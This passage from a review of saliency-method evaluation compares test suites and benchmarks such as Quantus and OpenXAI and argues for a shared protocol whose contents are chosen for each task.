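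Kaspar's (2024) MIT master's thesis, *A Test Suite for Saliency Method Evaluation Metrics*, standardises the tests for one attribute, input sensitivity. *Saliency Cards* had called for test suites of this kind. Kaspar's suite includes tests of completeness, deletion, faithfulness and robustness, with perturbations ranging from adversarial changes to minor variations. Kaspar ran it on images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the methods responded to changes in the input in significantly different ways. Running the same tests on both kinds of data is a clear advance over comparing separate papers. However, each kind of data still needs a unit to perturb and a replacement for it, so a gap between image and text results could come from those choices.

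Toolkits such as the Python library *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) standardise the code. When the paper compared it with other libraries, Quantus had 27 metrics and none of the others had more than two. It sorts these metrics into faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests. These categories don't match the attributes on a saliency card. For example, Quantus puts input invariance and completeness under axiomatic tests, while Boggust and colleagues put both under input sensitivity. A tester should therefore name the test as well as its category.

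Quantus leaves the main choices to the user. The example in the paper replaces removed pixels with black and ignores the signs of the scores, so someone who copies it makes both choices without weighing them. Hedström and colleagues know this risk and added warnings to the code, and the documentation includes an analysis of how the choice of pixel replacement changes the ranking of methods. A copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists images, time series and tables as supported, but language only as "next up".

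*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) standardises more. Its first release includes seven real data sets, a generator of artificial ones, 16 trained models, six saliency methods, a random baseline, 11 metrics and public leaderboards. Two teams that use it are testing the same model on the same data, which neither Quantus nor the checklist can guarantee. It also measures fairness, as the gap in faithfulness or stability between a majority and a minority group. However, it covers less, since the release contains only tabular data and its models are small neural networks and logistic regressions.

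The benchmark by Lee and colleagues fixes both the data and the expected answer. Its generators include two for images and one for text, which plants a trigger phrase. The benchmark by Li and colleagues fixes the metrics for photographs and film reviews, and its code accepts new models and methods. Neither benchmark provides a way to make a removal test equally severe for images and text.

### Common tests or tests for one task

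When Boggust and colleagues showed people the variety of existing tests, one developer of saliency methods replied, "I want to see the metrics on that specific use case." Interviewees imagined a tool that would run a suite of tests on their own model and data and produce a customised saliency card. This wish is reasonable because Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one data set may not hold on another, and Hedström and colleagues say that no metric suits every task.

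Some properties of explanations may be impossible to test in the same way for everyone. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists twelve properties that explanations should have and recommends combining tests that cover as many of them as possible. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied this list to a related kind of map that shows which features make a model uncertain. They implemented four of the properties and left out the other eight because those depend on the application or on users, or raise conceptual problems. They cite a survey in which Quantus covered six of the twelve, more than any other toolkit. Common software can therefore standardise only part of what users care about.

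If every team designs its own test, however, the results are not comparable, which is why the table in *Saliency Cards* has so many empty cells. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, identifies this variability as a significant barrier to standard metrics. A tailored test also makes it easier to choose settings that favour a preferred method, as Wickstrøm and colleagues showed on chest X-rays.

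A shared procedure with task-specific contents can give both sides most of what they want. The order of removal, the score, the controls and the rule for judging the result can stay the same across tasks. The user chooses the model, the data, the unit to remove and a replacement that makes sense for the task, such as intact bone for a fracture detector, and records these choices before seeing any results. Scores from different tasks still can't be compared directly, but readers can compare whether a method beat random order in each task, and by what fraction of the possible loss.

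The user should also run the unaltered protocol once on a public model and data set. If the scores match the published ones, the code works, and any later difference comes from the user's own model and data. This check is worth the time because Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular library. For images, Klein and colleagues have published all 326,790 of their saliency maps and 378,000 scores, so the user can check an implementation against them without recomputing the maps.

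Common tests matter most to people who can't run their own. One interviewee, a computational biologist, uploads data to other companies' models through a web page and gets back only a prediction. The radiologist had never used a saliency method and would depend on a software vendor. Both could ask a vendor for results from a published protocol and have someone else repeat the test. If the vendor had designed the test, they would have no independent result to compare with the vendor's.
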